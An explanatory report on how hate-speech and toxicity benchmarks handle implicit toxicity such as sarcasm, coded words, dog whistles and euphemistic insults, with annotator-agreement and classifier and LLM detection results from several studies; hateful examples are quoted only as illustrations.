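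The rewriting criterion removes many texts that are toxic throughout. The French filter rejected about half of the Reddit comments that Perspective had scored at 75 or more out of 100, but only 22 per cent of those between 50 and 75. The higher-scoring comments probably failed more often because they contained little besides hostility, not because they were too subtle. Only 600 of the 3,488 Japanese sentences that the annotator considered entered the dataset, and most of the others failed because the whole text was toxic.

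The Hinglish data could include covert aggression but the Hebrew data could not, so a system's average score across the fifteen languages combines results based on different definitions of toxicity.

### From rewriting data to toxicity classifiers

Restricting data to explicit toxicity suits rewriting, but it could cause problems if developers trained moderation systems on the same data. TextDetox has two separate datasets. One pairs toxic texts with neutral versions and covers only explicit toxicity. The other labels single texts as "toxic" or "non-toxic". On its dataset page, TextDetox (2024) lists 5,000 such texts per language, half of them toxic. The texts come mostly from existing collections, including Jigsaw's comments, Amharic hate speech and hostile posts in Hindi, so the explicit-only rule does not automatically apply to them.

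Developers use the single-text dataset for general toxicity detection. The organisers trained a classifier on it to score the participants' rewrites, then released the classifier publicly. The project's page, TextDetox's *Multilingual Text Detoxification with Parallel Data*, shows about 23,800 recent downloads. remisultan's *TextDetox Multilingual Toxicity Classification Dataset* is a repackaged version with 60,667 training texts and 10,707 test texts in 14 languages. Someone who uses the classifier to moderate a forum is applying a mixture of definitions of toxicity from many earlier projects.

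Veiled attacks may be labelled harmless in the Ukrainian data. In the final check for *MultiParaDetox*, workers answered whether a text contained insults or obscene words, and Dementieva and colleagues trained a Ukrainian toxicity classifier on additional answers of this kind. A worker who takes the question literally will answer "no" for a sarcastic or coded attack. How often this happens depends on which texts the workers see. A search for obscene words yields few veiled attacks, but a random sample can include them. *Toxicity Classification in Ukrainian* (2024) describes a random sample of tweets of five to twenty words. It also describes hidden test questions meant to catch careless workers, but these cannot catch a worker who correctly follows a narrow instruction.

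### Rewriting needs neutral content, but detection does not

Dementieva and colleagues say they restricted *MultiParaDetox* to overt toxicity mainly because a polite rewrite can preserve a rude text's message when that message is harmless. The message of an implicitly toxic text is hostile, so a rewrite either keeps the hostility or changes the meaning. They describe their task as paraphrasing from a rude style into a neutral one, and add that sarcasm and racism would require a different definition.

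*Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing* (Gusev, 2022) reports that the organisers of an earlier Russian-language competition counted a text as toxic if it contained insults or obscene and rude words. Gusev's system turned a sentence calling some people "bastards" into one saying how bad they were. Annotators still judged the new version toxic. The system had replaced the insult, but the meaning of the sentence was itself contemptuous.

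The scoring in these competitions makes the conflict measurable. Each rewrite receives three values between 0 and 1, and the joint score is the average over all texts of

non-toxicity × similarity to the original × fluency

When a message is hateful, a system loses points for toxicity if it keeps the message and for similarity if it changes it. In the Russian test for *MultiParaDetox*, a small Llama model had the highest non-toxicity score, 0.90, but a similarity of only 0.29. Its joint score was 0.20, lower than the 0.25 for copying the toxic sentences unchanged. Part of the low similarity came from Llama sometimes writing unrelated text, but the result still shows that a system gets little credit for removing toxicity at the expense of meaning.

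This argument does not apply to a detector, which only has to classify a text as toxic or not. "Immigrants are scum" is easy to detect but nearly impossible to rewrite. The argument therefore justifies the scope of TextDetox, but not the same scope for a moderation benchmark. Rewriting is also not the only alternative to deletion, since Dementieva and colleagues themselves point to research on countering implied stereotypes.

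Dang and D'Elia defend the restriction as a starting point. They consider subtle toxicity just as dangerous, but argue that researchers have to break a problem into manageable steps. They also mention that heavy-handed rewriting could feel like censorship, and other builders have the same concern about detection. Starting with the easier cases is reasonable as long as the harder ones follow, but the 2025 edition added languages and better scoring methods, not new types of toxicity.

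### Annotators may agree less on implicit cases

A benchmark is of little use if people cannot agree on its labels. *Latent Hatred* provides some evidence that implicit hate causes this problem. Three crowd workers classified each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. At least two workers agreed on 95.3 per cent of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6 per cent. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in the labels comes from differences between the tweets rather than between the workers, was 0.616, which ElSherief and colleagues call moderate. Since they had already removed most openly hateful tweets, this figure mainly reflects tweets that are hard to classify.

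Ocampo and colleagues obtained higher agreement for ISHate, a dataset they assembled from seven earlier ones. In a pilot with 100 messages from each source, Cohen's kappa was 0.793 for the distinction between explicit and implicit messages and 0.730 for the distinction between subtle and non-subtle ones. The four annotators had training in linguistics or computational linguistics and used the pilot to settle on clear guidelines.

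The two results are not directly comparable, because the intraclass correlation and kappa measure different things and the annotators answered different questions. The workers for *Latent Hatred* decided at the same time whether a tweet was hateful and whether the hate was implicit, while the ISHate figures cover only how hate is expressed. For the Persian tweets of 2026, Bokaei and colleagues measured agreement on each question separately and found it lower for implicitness. This does not show that annotators disagree more about whether implicit texts are toxic than about whether explicit ones are. To test that directly, the same people would have to judge only whether texts are toxic, with agreement reported separately for implicit and explicit texts.

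Restricting toxicity to overt wording does not guarantee high agreement either. Gusev asked five crowd workers per text whether his system's rewrites were free of insults and rude words. They agreed 90 per cent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.46. Only about one in ten texts in a collection he labelled this way was toxic, so much of the raw agreement could be due to chance. However, the texts were borderline cases because a system had already tried to remove the offensive words.

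Training seems to help annotators label implicit hate. The research assistants who sorted tweets into the six categories of *Latent Hatred* did much better than crowd workers, but only after seven practice rounds with discussion. Low agreement is therefore partly due to limited money and preparation. It is a good reason not to give implicit cases to untrained workers with a short definition, but a weaker reason to leave those cases out altogether.

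### How rare implicit toxicity is

Builders may also leave out implicit toxicity because they find too few examples. When Wiegand and colleagues checked eight English datasets from 2010 to 2020 against their lexicon, the share of abusive posts containing a listed word ranged from 32.7 per cent in the Kumar dataset to 76.7 per cent in the data for Google's Toxic Comment Classification Challenge. By this measure, implicit abuse was not rare, making up between a quarter and two-thirds of the abusive posts in each dataset.

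The lexicon is only a proxy, but Wiegand and colleagues measured its error rates in samples from five of the datasets, so the estimates can be corrected. In the Kumar dataset, 67.3 per cent of abusive posts had no listed word, and 11.4 per cent of the sampled posts without one were explicit. That adds 0.673 × 11.4, or 7.7 percentage points, to the explicit share.

| Dataset | Explicit share according to the lexicon | Explicit posts among the rest | Corrected explicit share |
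|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | 32.7% | 11.4% | 40% |
| SBFrames | 37.6% | 10.0% | 44% |
| Waseem | 44.4% | 7.8% | 49% |
| Warner | 51.3% | 8.8% | 56% |
| OffensEval | 54.0% | 34.4% | 70% |

The lexicon can also hide implicit abuse. A post that calls Jews "sneaky" and accuses them of controlling the world through banks counts as explicit because of that word, although it also contains an antisemitic stereotype. The share of posts that count as explicit also depends on which words are on the list. ElSherief and colleagues searched the hateful posts in several datasets for swear words. In the Waseem dataset, 17.6 per cent of the hateful posts contained one, whereas 44.4 per cent contained a word from the abuse lexicon.

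Individual kinds of implicit abuse were scarce in these samples. Among posts without a listed word, an average of 15.0 per cent presented a group as criminals and 12.4 per cent contained another stereotype. Dehumanisation accounted for 1.9 per cent, euphemistic constructions for 1.8 per cent and sarcasm for 0.4 per cent, or about nine posts out of 2,500. The shares of all abuse are lower still, because these percentages exclude posts with a listed word.

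Suppose one post in ten is abusive, half of the abusive posts contain no listed word, and 0.4 per cent of those are sarcastic. Then only one post in 5,000 is a sarcastic attack with no listed word, and a benchmark builder would need a random sample of about 2.5 million posts to collect 500 of them.

But how often a type appears in a dataset depends on where the builders collected their posts. Jokes made up 40.8 per cent of the sample from SBFrames, whose builders had used joke forums on Reddit, and none of the samples from Kumar and OffensEval. Abusive comparisons such as "You sing like a dying bird" averaged 0.4 per cent. Yet when Wiegand and colleagues examined a general collection of comparisons, two-thirds of the negative ones about people were abusive, and about three-quarters of those were implicit. Labelling rules also affect the figures. Ocampo and colleagues allowed several labels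 per message and found irony in 22 per cent of their implicit messages and euphemism in 4 per cent.

ElSherief and colleagues showed how builders can search for implicit cases. They started with the accounts of hate groups and obtained 4,909 tweets labelled as implicit hate, but after closer labelling only 134 were ironic and 57 threatening. They then trained a classifier on the labelled tweets, ran it on 364,300 others and had experts check 1,800 candidates for each of the three smallest categories. Together with texts from two other datasets, this raised the totals to 797 ironic and 666 threatening. They caution that examples found by a classifier may be easier than average.

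Language models have since made such searches easier. For the Hebrew data in TextDetox 2025, a model identified implicitly offensive comments, but the builders discarded them to avoid ambiguous cases. Implicit hate can still be uncommon in newer data, as it was in the Persian tweets of 2026. Its rarity now seems a better reason to run a targeted search than to leave implicit toxicity out, although people still need to check what the model finds.

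### Models can learn the wrong clues

A targeted search creates a different difficulty. If builders look for implicit abuse where certain groups are under attack, the groups' names may appear mostly in abusive posts. Wiegand and colleagues found this in SBFrames:

| Word in the post | Share of posts labelled abusive |
|---|---|
| woman | 67.3% |
| lesbian | 71.7% |
| gay | 75.2% |
| black | 87.2% |
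| muslim | 87.8% |
| jew | 93.8% |

In the dataset, a classifier that flagged every post with the word "Jew" would be right about 94 per cent of the time on such posts, without recognising any stereotypes. Elsewhere, it would wrongly flag a post about a Jewish holiday. Removing group names does not solve the problem, because a reference to Hitler or ISIS can still reveal which group a post is about. A classifier can also succeed on the jokes by recognising their format, since most consist of a question and a short answer, and more than 80 per cent are abusive.

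Wiegand and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which classifiers trained on data with much implicit abuse did poorly on other datasets, while those trained on mostly explicit abuse did reasonably well. This gives builders a practical reason to prefer explicit data. But the classifiers trained on mostly explicit abuse may also have relied on a shortcut, the presence of offensive words, which works on many datasets because the same insults recur. This shortcut does not help detect abuse that contains no such words.

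Wiegand and colleagues conclude that builders should choose harmless examples more carefully. To teach a classifier to recognise claims that a group is criminal, they would collect sentences in which the group "murders" someone and harmless ones in which it "criticises" someone. They also recommend a separate dataset for each kind of implicit abuse, since 1,000 varied examples may be more useful than 10,000 repetitive ones. Even openly hostile phrases appear in harmless texts. Of 50 tweets containing "homosexuality is unnatural", 76 per cent reported the claim and clearly opposed it.

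Recent datasets follow this advice unevenly. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, the preview of TextDetox's single-text dataset shows about a hundred English texts labelled non-toxic. Most mention a nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation, as in "I'm a woman and I endorse this message". Such examples discourage a classifier from treating a group's name as a sign of abuse. By contrast, the dataset that Machlovi and colleagues merged in 2025 combines slur comments, nearly all labelled unsafe, with forum sentences that are mostly not labelled unsafe. A classifier would get most of these labels right just by telling the two sources apart.

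## Sarcasm and coded references to groups

Sarcasm and coded references both let a writer attack a group without using an offensive word, but readers miss them for different reasons. They miss a sarcastic compliment when they take it literally, and they miss a coded reference when they don't know what it stands for. In 2016, for example, some Twitter users wrote "Skype" for "Jew", which a reader who didn't know the code could not learn by rereading the tweet.

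The annotators of the Persian tweets did not all recognise the same historical allusions, and they also had trouble with sarcasm. Bokaei and colleagues report that the annotators mostly disagreed about whether a sarcastic remark was hateful or merely critical. A benchmark that covers sarcasm and coded references therefore needs harmless sarcastic texts for comparison and annotators who know the code.

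### Working out a sarcastic claim

Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026), in *SarcasTraps*, tested how well hate speech detectors cope with sarcasm in Turkish. They collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a discussion site where users write short entries under a shared title. One title translates as "The invasion of Caddebostan Beach by Syrians", after a beach in Istanbul. An entry below it appears to defend the Syrians, but a reader can get from its wording to a hostile claim in four steps:

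1. Taken literally, the writer sympathises with the Syrians, calls them "our brothers" and asks whether people tired from a war shouldn't "enjoy the beach a little bit".
2. The sympathy does not fit the rest. The title calls the visitors invaders, and the writer treats war as something that merely tires people out.
3. The reader concludes that the writer means the opposite: the Syrians are not brothers, and people who fled a war have no business enjoying a beach.
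4. This claim is hostile to Syrian refugees as a group, so the entry is hate speech under the dataset's definition.

The writer also mentions the Ansar, the people of Medina who sheltered Muhammad and his followers, so readers need some religious history to fully understand the text.

Sarcasm on a sensitive subject can also be harmless. Under a title asking whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world, someone answered that minibus and taxi drivers do. The annotators labelled this entry sarcastic but not hateful. Their instructions were to reconstruct the intended claim of every sarcastic entry before deciding whether it was hateful.

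Three native speakers labelled all the entries independently. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.755 for hate speech and 0.659 for sarcasm, so they agreed more on whether an entry was hateful than on whether it was sarcastic. After they had discussed their disagreements, the entries fell into four groups:

| | Not hateful | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Not sarcastic | 124 | 154 |
| Sarcastic | 107 | 94 |

Metin and Keküllüoğlu deliberately looked under titles likely to attract hostility towards Greeks, Jews or Israelis, and immigrants, so these numbers do not measure how common sarcastic hate is on the site.

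Metin and Keküllüoğlu tested six systems. Four were encoders, fairly small language models that researchers train on labelled examples to classify texts. To produce these four, they trained BERTurk, a Turkish model, and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual one, separately on two existing Turkish hate speech datasets, SU-HS and a collection of tweets compiled by Mayda and colleagues. They trained each combination five times and averaged the results. The other two, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, are general-purpose LLMs, which received a definition of hate speech but no labelled examples.

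| System | Recall, not sarcastic | Recall, sarcastic | Precision, not sarcastic | Precision, sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, SU-HS | 78.7% | 37.2% | 87.1% | 69.2% |
| BERTurk, Mayda | 81.8% | 40.4% | 83.8% | 60.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, SU-HS | 67.5% | 29.4% | 89.8% | 74.6% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, Mayda | 65.5% | 31.7% | 85.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 81.9% | 82.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.1% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 52.6% |

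The encoders missed far more hate when it was sarcastic, with recall 34 to 42 percentage points lower. The move to an unfamiliar website does not explain this drop, because on the entries without sarcasm, the encoders trained on SU-HS had a higher F1 than on their own test data, and the other two lost at most 7 points. All four encoder set-ups missed the same 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries. Mock praise and implied threats were typical of the entries they missed.

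On sarcastic entries, the LLMs kept most of their recall but produced many more false positives. The published figures imply that GPT-4.1 flagged 59 of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries, or 55 per cent, compared with 26 per cent of the harmless entries without sarcasm. Llama flagged 64 of the 107, including 46 that GPT-4.1 also flagged. Metin and Keküllüoğlu found that the LLMs often mistook sarcastic political criticism for hate speech.

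Since 94 of the 201 sarcastic entries are hateful, a program that flagged every sarcastic entry would have an F1 of 0.64. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 and Llama 0.62, so neither was much good at telling hateful sarcasm from harmless sarcasm. This weakness would not show up in a benchmark containing only the hateful entries, where GPT-4.1 would have a recall of 82 per cent and no false alarms. Both LLMs are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

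### Hostile jokes and the claim to be joking

Jokes often leave the listener to infer the hostile part. In one example from a benchmark of harmful humour, a man compares his wife to a treasure and adds that finding her takes a map and a shovel. The listener has to infer that he buried her, because he doesn't mention violence.

Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026), in *Harm or Humor*, collected 3,000 written jokes, about 6,000 memes and 1,200 videos, mostly in English and Arabic. Seven volunteers labelled each item as safe, explicitly harmful or implicitly harmful. The table gives the recall of GPT-5.2, a more recent model than those in the Turkish test:

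| Material | Implicit harm | Explicit harm |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 87.9% | 90.4% |
| Arabic text | 71.9% | 85.6% |
| English memes | 49.7% | 88.5% |
| Arabic memes | 42.0% | 47.4% |

GPT-5.2 detected implicit harm in English text almost as often as explicit harm, but it missed half of the implicit cases in English memes, where the joke may depend on combining a picture with a caption.

The good result for English text partly reflects a broad definition of harm. Under the guidelines, a joke is harmful if it contains sexual, violent, racial or similar themes that could cause discomfort. A pun about a student who takes Viagra before an exam counts as explicitly harmful, although it attacks nobody. A model can therefore do well by recognising sensitive topics. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged only about 8 per cent of the safe English text jokes, but those jokes are supposed to contain no sensitive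 themes. The harmless sarcasm that Metin and Keküllüoğlu collected is a much harder test because it comes from discussions of the same groups as the hateful sarcasm.

People who post hostile jokes can answer criticism by saying they were only joking. *Humour as an online safety issue* (Matamoros-Fernández, Bartolo and Troynar, 2023) argues that people have often overlooked the harm humour can do because it seems unserious. A writer's intention is hard to establish because writers mix irony, exaggeration and parody, and a joke can spread to readers who never saw the original conversation. The paper also found that the rules of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok all gave satire and parody special protection, but none properly defined either term.

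Someone who uses this defence may admit that a joke demeans a group but deny having meant it. The philosopher Jennifer Saul describes a similar tactic on Oxford University Press's blog. A "figleaf" is a remark such as "I'm not a racist" that a speaker adds to a racist statement, and it persuades some listeners that the statement may not be so racist. Benchmark builders can avoid judging sincerity by labelling what a joke implies about a group. This fits the view of Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues that jokes about marginalised groups can do harm regardless of intent.

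The evidence for that harm is mixed. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues cite psychological studies in which such jokes increased tolerance of discrimination. *Humour Against Binge Drinking During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of a cartoon campaign, cites other research suggesting that hearing such jokes may not change attitudes. But people who already dislike the group may feel freer to express their dislike. The two findings are compatible if the jokes mainly affect what prejudiced people think they can get away with.

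Another open question is whether a system should consider who is telling the joke. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) swapped the speaker and the listener while keeping everything else the same. Models judged jokes told by members of privileged groups to be malicious up to 64.7 per cent more often, and rated their social harm up to 1.5 points higher on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues treat this as unfair, whereas Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues want platforms to take the speaker's social position into account. A benchmark of isolated texts can't settle this question because it has no information about the speaker.

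Information about the speaker would have helped with a Polish Facebook post from April 2023. It showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. To understand the joke, a reader has to recognise the flag and see that "hang" also refers to suicide. According to the Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, users reported the post 12 times. Meta's systems sent only two reports to human reviewers, who both left the post up.

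Meta told the Board that these decisions followed a strict reading of its guidelines, under which an attack on a flag is an attack on a concept rather than on people. It later concluded that the caption had to be about people, because a concept cannot hang itself. The user's profile contained the sentence "I am a transphobe", which would have removed most of the doubt, but an annotator who saw only the post would not have known this.

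### Words with a second meaning for some readers

The curtain post contains most of the clues an attentive reader needs, but a code word may offer none to someone who has not learned it. In autumn 2016, some Twitter users began replacing the names of ethnic and religious groups with unrelated words, including the names of several technology companies. One purpose was to get past automated filters. People use algospeak for the same reason, substituting other words for ones they expect software to penalise.

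Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, tried to separate coded uses of these words from ordinary ones. A tweet calling for "skypes" to be gassed is about Jews, whereas "I skype my mom everyday" is about video calls. They labelled 1,048 tweets as hateful and 951 as benign. The benign tweets included one that used several code words to warn a racist user that other people understood them, so a rule that flagged every coded use would have wrongly flagged it.

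Magu and colleagues' classifier checked which common words appeared in each tweet. It classified 79 per cent of the tweets correctly, missing 17 per cent of the hateful ones and wrongly flagging 25 per cent of the benign ones. It could do this because of the words surrounding the code words. "Gas", "white" and "destroy" were among the terms most strongly associated with hateful tweets, along with triple brackets, which antisemitic users placed around the names of Jews. Some political hashtags were also among these terms, so part of the classifier's success may have come from recognising political allegiance. The team collected the tweets by searching for code words they already knew, so the result does not show that the classifier could detect a new one.

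A company name used for an ethnic group looks out of place and may make a reader suspicious, but a political dog whistle makes sense even to people who miss its second meaning. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, define dog whistles as expressions that convey one meaning to a broad audience and another, often hateful, to a narrow one. They cite a 2019 speech in which the American senator Josh Hawley called for an end to "the cosmopolitan experiment". Many listeners take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly or well travelled, while others recognise it as an old way of referring to Jews.

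Following earlier work in linguistics, Mendelsohn and colleagues explain that a speaker's choice of words conveys both a literal message and a signal about the speaker's identity or allegiances. Members of the in-group notice the signal and use it to work out the covert meaning, while everyone else receives only the literal message. If someone objects, the speaker can insist on the literal meaning and point out that they never named the targeted group.

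This deniability is effective because the literal meaning is often the intended one. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most expressions in their collection have harmless meanings that may be more common than the covert ones. Antisemitic writers have used "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as code, but nearly everyone else uses them to talk about finance. An annotator who sees a single sentence often cannot know which meaning the writer intended. More posts by the same author, or replies from readers who took up the covert meaning, would be better evidence than the sentence itself. Without such evidence, labeling the sentence "uncertain" would be more accurate than forcing a choice.

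A covert meaning is not necessarily hostile. Mendelsohn and colleagues mention "wonder-working power", a phrase that signals to evangelical Christians that the speaker is one of them. A system trained to find dog whistles would still have to classify each one as toxic or not.

They also tested how dog whistles, or coded names for groups, affect toxicity scores. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, and filled the gaps with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles. They scored the resulting 7,665 sentences with Perspective. On average, sentences with dog whistles received lower toxicity scores than those with ordinary group names or slurs.

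The rest of each sentence stayed the same, so the sentence often remained openly hostile and only its target was coded. Perspective apparently relied on the group's name to recognise an attack. Sentences with slurs scored lower on average than sentences with ordinary group names, which gives this explanation some support, and Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective did not recognise some slurs as references to groups. Group names can become a shortcut for detecting abuse, which is a problem for the benchmark builders, and a system that has learned this shortcut can also fail when the name is missing.

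### Why lists of code words go out of date

A developer could add known code words to a lexicon. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled 340 dog whistles, with explanations and examples of their use, but note that dog whistles keep changing. Users have a reason to abandon a code once outsiders understand it, because it no longer protects them.

Mendelsohn and colleagues illustrate this with the name Willie Horton. In the 1988 presidential campaign, supporters of George Bush ran a television advertisement about Horton, a Black man who had committed a rape while on leave from prison, where he was serving a life sentence for murder. The advertisement did not mention race, and its appeal to racial fear stayed implicit until critics called it racist. The researchers traced the name through speeches in the US Congress, using voting records to estimate each speaker's ideology. In 1988 the speakers who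 used it were very conservative on average, but soon afterwards the average became much more liberal. The researchers conclude that the name had stopped working as a dog whistle.

Turnover can quickly weaken a list of coded terms. Suppose a list covers 80 per cent of coded posts, all its terms are equally common, and every month users replace 5 per cent of the listed terms still in use with new ones. After a year, the list covers 0.8 × 0.95^12, or 43 per cent, of coded posts. The list can also have low precision. If 50 out of every 1,000 posts containing a listed word use it as code, a filter that flags them all has a precision of 5 per cent. Once users abandon the code, the filter flags only ordinary uses and its precision falls to zero.

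Researchers have tried to keep up with new coded terms by searching for them automatically. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) describes a system that collects posts from hate speech communities and looks for words that play the same grammatical role as known hate words. If a community uses "skypes" in sentences where it would normally use a slur, the system can suggest the word as a possible code. The system finds candidates that no lexicon contains, but someone still has to check them, and the community has to be found first.

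Even an up-to-date list cannot show which meaning applies in a particular post. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) treats this as a problem of choosing between a word's senses. "Soy" usually refers to a food, but some right-wing users apply it to people or things they consider liberal and therefore weak. The project built a large dataset of dog whistles used in their coded sense, so that researchers could train and test models on uses in context rather than the words alone.

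LLMs may have learned many coded terms from their training text. When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 about the terms in their glossary, only 8.5 per cent of its answers contained the covert meaning. The figure rose to 54.3 per cent when the prompt defined dog whistles and asked what the term "secretly" meant. GPT-3 answered correctly 56 per cent of the time for terms from formal politics, but only 29 per cent for online slang. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the effect of the prompt matters for moderation because a moderation system has to detect a coded term without a moderator pointing it out.

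Newer models can detect more coded language. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) tested them on Chinese texts with and without coded language, which was not necessarily hateful. When the prompt explained the main ways of encoding a message, GPT-5.4 classified 84 per cent of the texts correctly, while the conventional trained classifiers scored below 69 per cent. GPT-5.4 was less reliable at locating the code, finding 62 per cent of the coded passages.

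Testing a model on old codes can overstate its ability to detect coded hate. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised articles that exposed particular dog whistles. The codes of 2016 have been public for a decade, so a current model could score well on them and still miss one that appeared last month. A benchmark of coded hate should therefore add new examples regularly and report results separately by date.

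### References to events and people

Some writers mention a person or an event instead of using a code word, and rely on readers to remember why it matters. One of the Persian tweets mocks religious people by mentioning a hug with "Chávez's mother". Readers will see only a vague complaint unless they know that Iran's president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad embraced Hugo Chávez's mother at the Venezuelan leader's funeral, which caused a religious controversy in Iran.

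Bokaei and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 on tweets from all ten years of their dataset and measured its F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100, for each kind of hate:

| Kind of hate | Share of implicit hate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | | 84 |
| Cultural or historical reference | 48% | 2 |
| Sarcasm or figurative language | 36% | 4 |
| Other indirect forms | 16% | 5 |

Llama 3 failed almost completely on every implicit form, including the coded references that make up nearly half of the implicit hate. Gemma 3, trained in the same way, also scored 84 on explicit hate and only about 6 on implicit hate. The overall macro F1 scores, 79 for Llama 3 and 78 for Gemma 3, do not reflect this failure because only 7 per cent of the hateful tweets are implicit.

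Bokaei and colleagues attribute the order of the three low scores to the amount of background knowledge each form requires. This is plausible, but the sample is too small to support it. The dataset's proportions imply about 43 implicit hateful tweets in the test set, so Llama 3's recall of 3.7 per cent means it identified only one or two of them. The gap between the score of 84 and the three low scores is convincing, but the differences between 2, 4 and 5 could easily be chance. A lack of examples may also explain part of the failure, since the training data contained only about 170 implicit hateful tweets, compared with roughly 2,300 explicit ones.

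The dataset also records which words convey the hostility. Bokaei and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 could find those words in tweets that were all hateful. Its F1 was 58 for explicit hate and 14 for implicit hate. In 80 per cent of its failures on implicit tweets, it marked no words. Names of people, places or organisations appeared in 43 per cent of the implicit passages and 13 per cent of the explicit ones, which fits the idea that the hostility often depends on what readers know about someone.

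GPT-5, which received no training on the Persian tweets, made a different mix of errors from the two trained models. It detected mockery that both of them missed in a tweet about a politician waving a key, the campaign symbol of former president Hassan Rouhani. But it also flagged a sarcastic joke that the nuclear deal with Iran was so great that people were still looking for its results. The annotators considered this criticism, not hate. The GPT-4.1 and Llama models in the Turkish test made the same kind of mistake.

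It is less clear whether GPT-5 misses less implicit hate overall. Bokaei and colleagues report that implicit tweets made up 22 per cent of the hate it missed, compared with 31 per cent for Llama 3. But that share also falls when a model misses more explicit hate, and GPT-5's overall macro F1 was only 68. If it missed 200 hateful tweets, for example, 44 of them would be implicit, which is about as many implicit tweets as the whole test set contains. A separate recall figure for implicit hate would show whether GPT-5 misses less of it.

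Platforms face the same choice between missed attacks and false alarms. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns two posts from May 2025 that used a monkey emoji to refer to Black people. In Brazil, someone captioned a film scene about two men fighting over a monkey to make it appear to be about football clubs competing for young Brazilian players. In Ireland, a commenter looked forward to having "glorious fun" with the people the emoji stood for. Meta's classifier rated the Brazilian post as harmless and could not confidently identify the language of the Irish comment, which was English. Human reviewers then left both up on appeal.

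Meta told the Oversight Board that its classifiers prioritise removing explicit violations to limit wrongful takedowns. This is much the same restriction as that of an explicit-only benchmark, and Meta's reason for it is defensible. A rule against the emoji would catch posts with very different purposes. When the Board examined the most popular public posts containing it, most were videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. In posts about Black people, some users used it as an insult, others to condemn racism, and some apparently to joke about themselves.

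The Board recommended that Meta audit its training data and regularly add new hateful uses of emojis in all languages. Meta had also begun using LLMs to review enforcement decisions, but mainly for posts that its other systems had already flagged for removal. An LLM used this way can prevent wrongful takedowns but cannot find coded attacks that those systems missed.

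## Three kinds of euphemism and how well they are detected

A euphemism is a mild expression used in place of a harsher one, unlike a coded reference, which disguises who is under attack. Researchers use "euphemism" for three practices that moderation systems need to treat differently. Euphemistic abuse is an insult in mild or positive words. Euphemistic labelling gives a harmful act a mild name. Algospeak replaces words that users expect automated filters to penalise.

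| | Euphemistic abuse | Euphemistic labelling | Algospeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "You inspire me to fall asleep" | "Enhanced interrogation" for torture | "Unalive" for "kill" |
| Who may be misled | A filter that looks for offensive words | Readers, about how bad the act is | A filter that looks for the ordinary word |
| Is the writer hostile? | Yes | Not necessarily | Often not |
| Does a toxicity label fit? | Yes | Only if the text is hostile for other reasons | Only if the text would be toxic in ordinary words |

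People who insult someone euphemistically want the target to understand, and people who write "unalive" want their readers to understand too. Of the three kinds, only euphemistic labelling can mislead human readers. Whether it makes them more tolerant of the act it describes is a separate, psychological question.

### Insults in mild words

Existing datasets contained too few euphemistic insults to train or test a classifier. Wiegand, Kampfmeier and colleagues (2023), in *Euphemistic Abuse*, therefore paid people to invent them:

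1. The researchers chose 97 abusive words that were specific enough to paraphrase and put them into short sentences such as "You are boring". They left out general slurs, which have no such specific meaning.
2. Crowd workers expressed each insult in a single sentence without an abusive word. The sentence still had to be clearly abusive to someone who knew nothing about the situation.
3. Five other workers judged each new sentence without seeing the original insult. If most of them considered it abusive, it received that label.
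4. The researchers shortened the abusive sentences to harmless fragments, and other workers completed these in a non-abusive way. For example, "I am glad we can only meet as often as we do" led to "I am glad we can spend time together".

The last step produced harmless sentences that closely resemble the insults, so a classifier cannot separate the two by topic or style. Most of the harmless sentences are negative in tone, like "You'll let anyone get away with their actions". In all, 631 people wrote or checked sentences, and the writers produced 10,538 of them. After the researchers removed near-duplicates and unsuitable sentences, 640 abusive and 1,157 harmless ones remained.

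The labels are fairly reliable but not clear-cut. The workers judged "Your testosterone is showing" abusive but not "You have testosterone coming out your ears". When the researchers had workers compare similar sentences like these side by side, about 7 per cent of the labels in the final dataset changed. One of the researchers also labelled 200 sentences, and agreement with the crowd's labels was 0.72 (kappa).

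The table shows how well several classifiers did. The F1 scores (0 to 100) are from the study, and the other two columns are estimates based on its precision and recall figures.

| Classifier | F1 | Abusive sentences flagged | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 62.6 | 5% | Under 1% |
| Model trained on ToxiGen | 62.0 | About two-thirds | About two-fifths |
| RoBERTa, trained on the new dataset | 64.5 | About a third | About a tenth |
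| RoBERTa with added GPT-3 text | 71.3 | About half | About a tenth |
| One human annotator | 78.3 | About two-thirds | About a tenth |

Perspective and the ToxiGen model have almost the same F1 but make opposite errors. Perspective flagged only about 33 sentences, of which 30 were abusive, and missed the other 610 insults. The ToxiGen model caught most of the insults but also flagged hundreds of harmless sentences. The F1 scores overstate Perspective's performance because the study calculated them from precision and recall averaged over both categories. With the more usual macro F1, Perspective would score about 44, compared with 39 for a program that never flagged anything.

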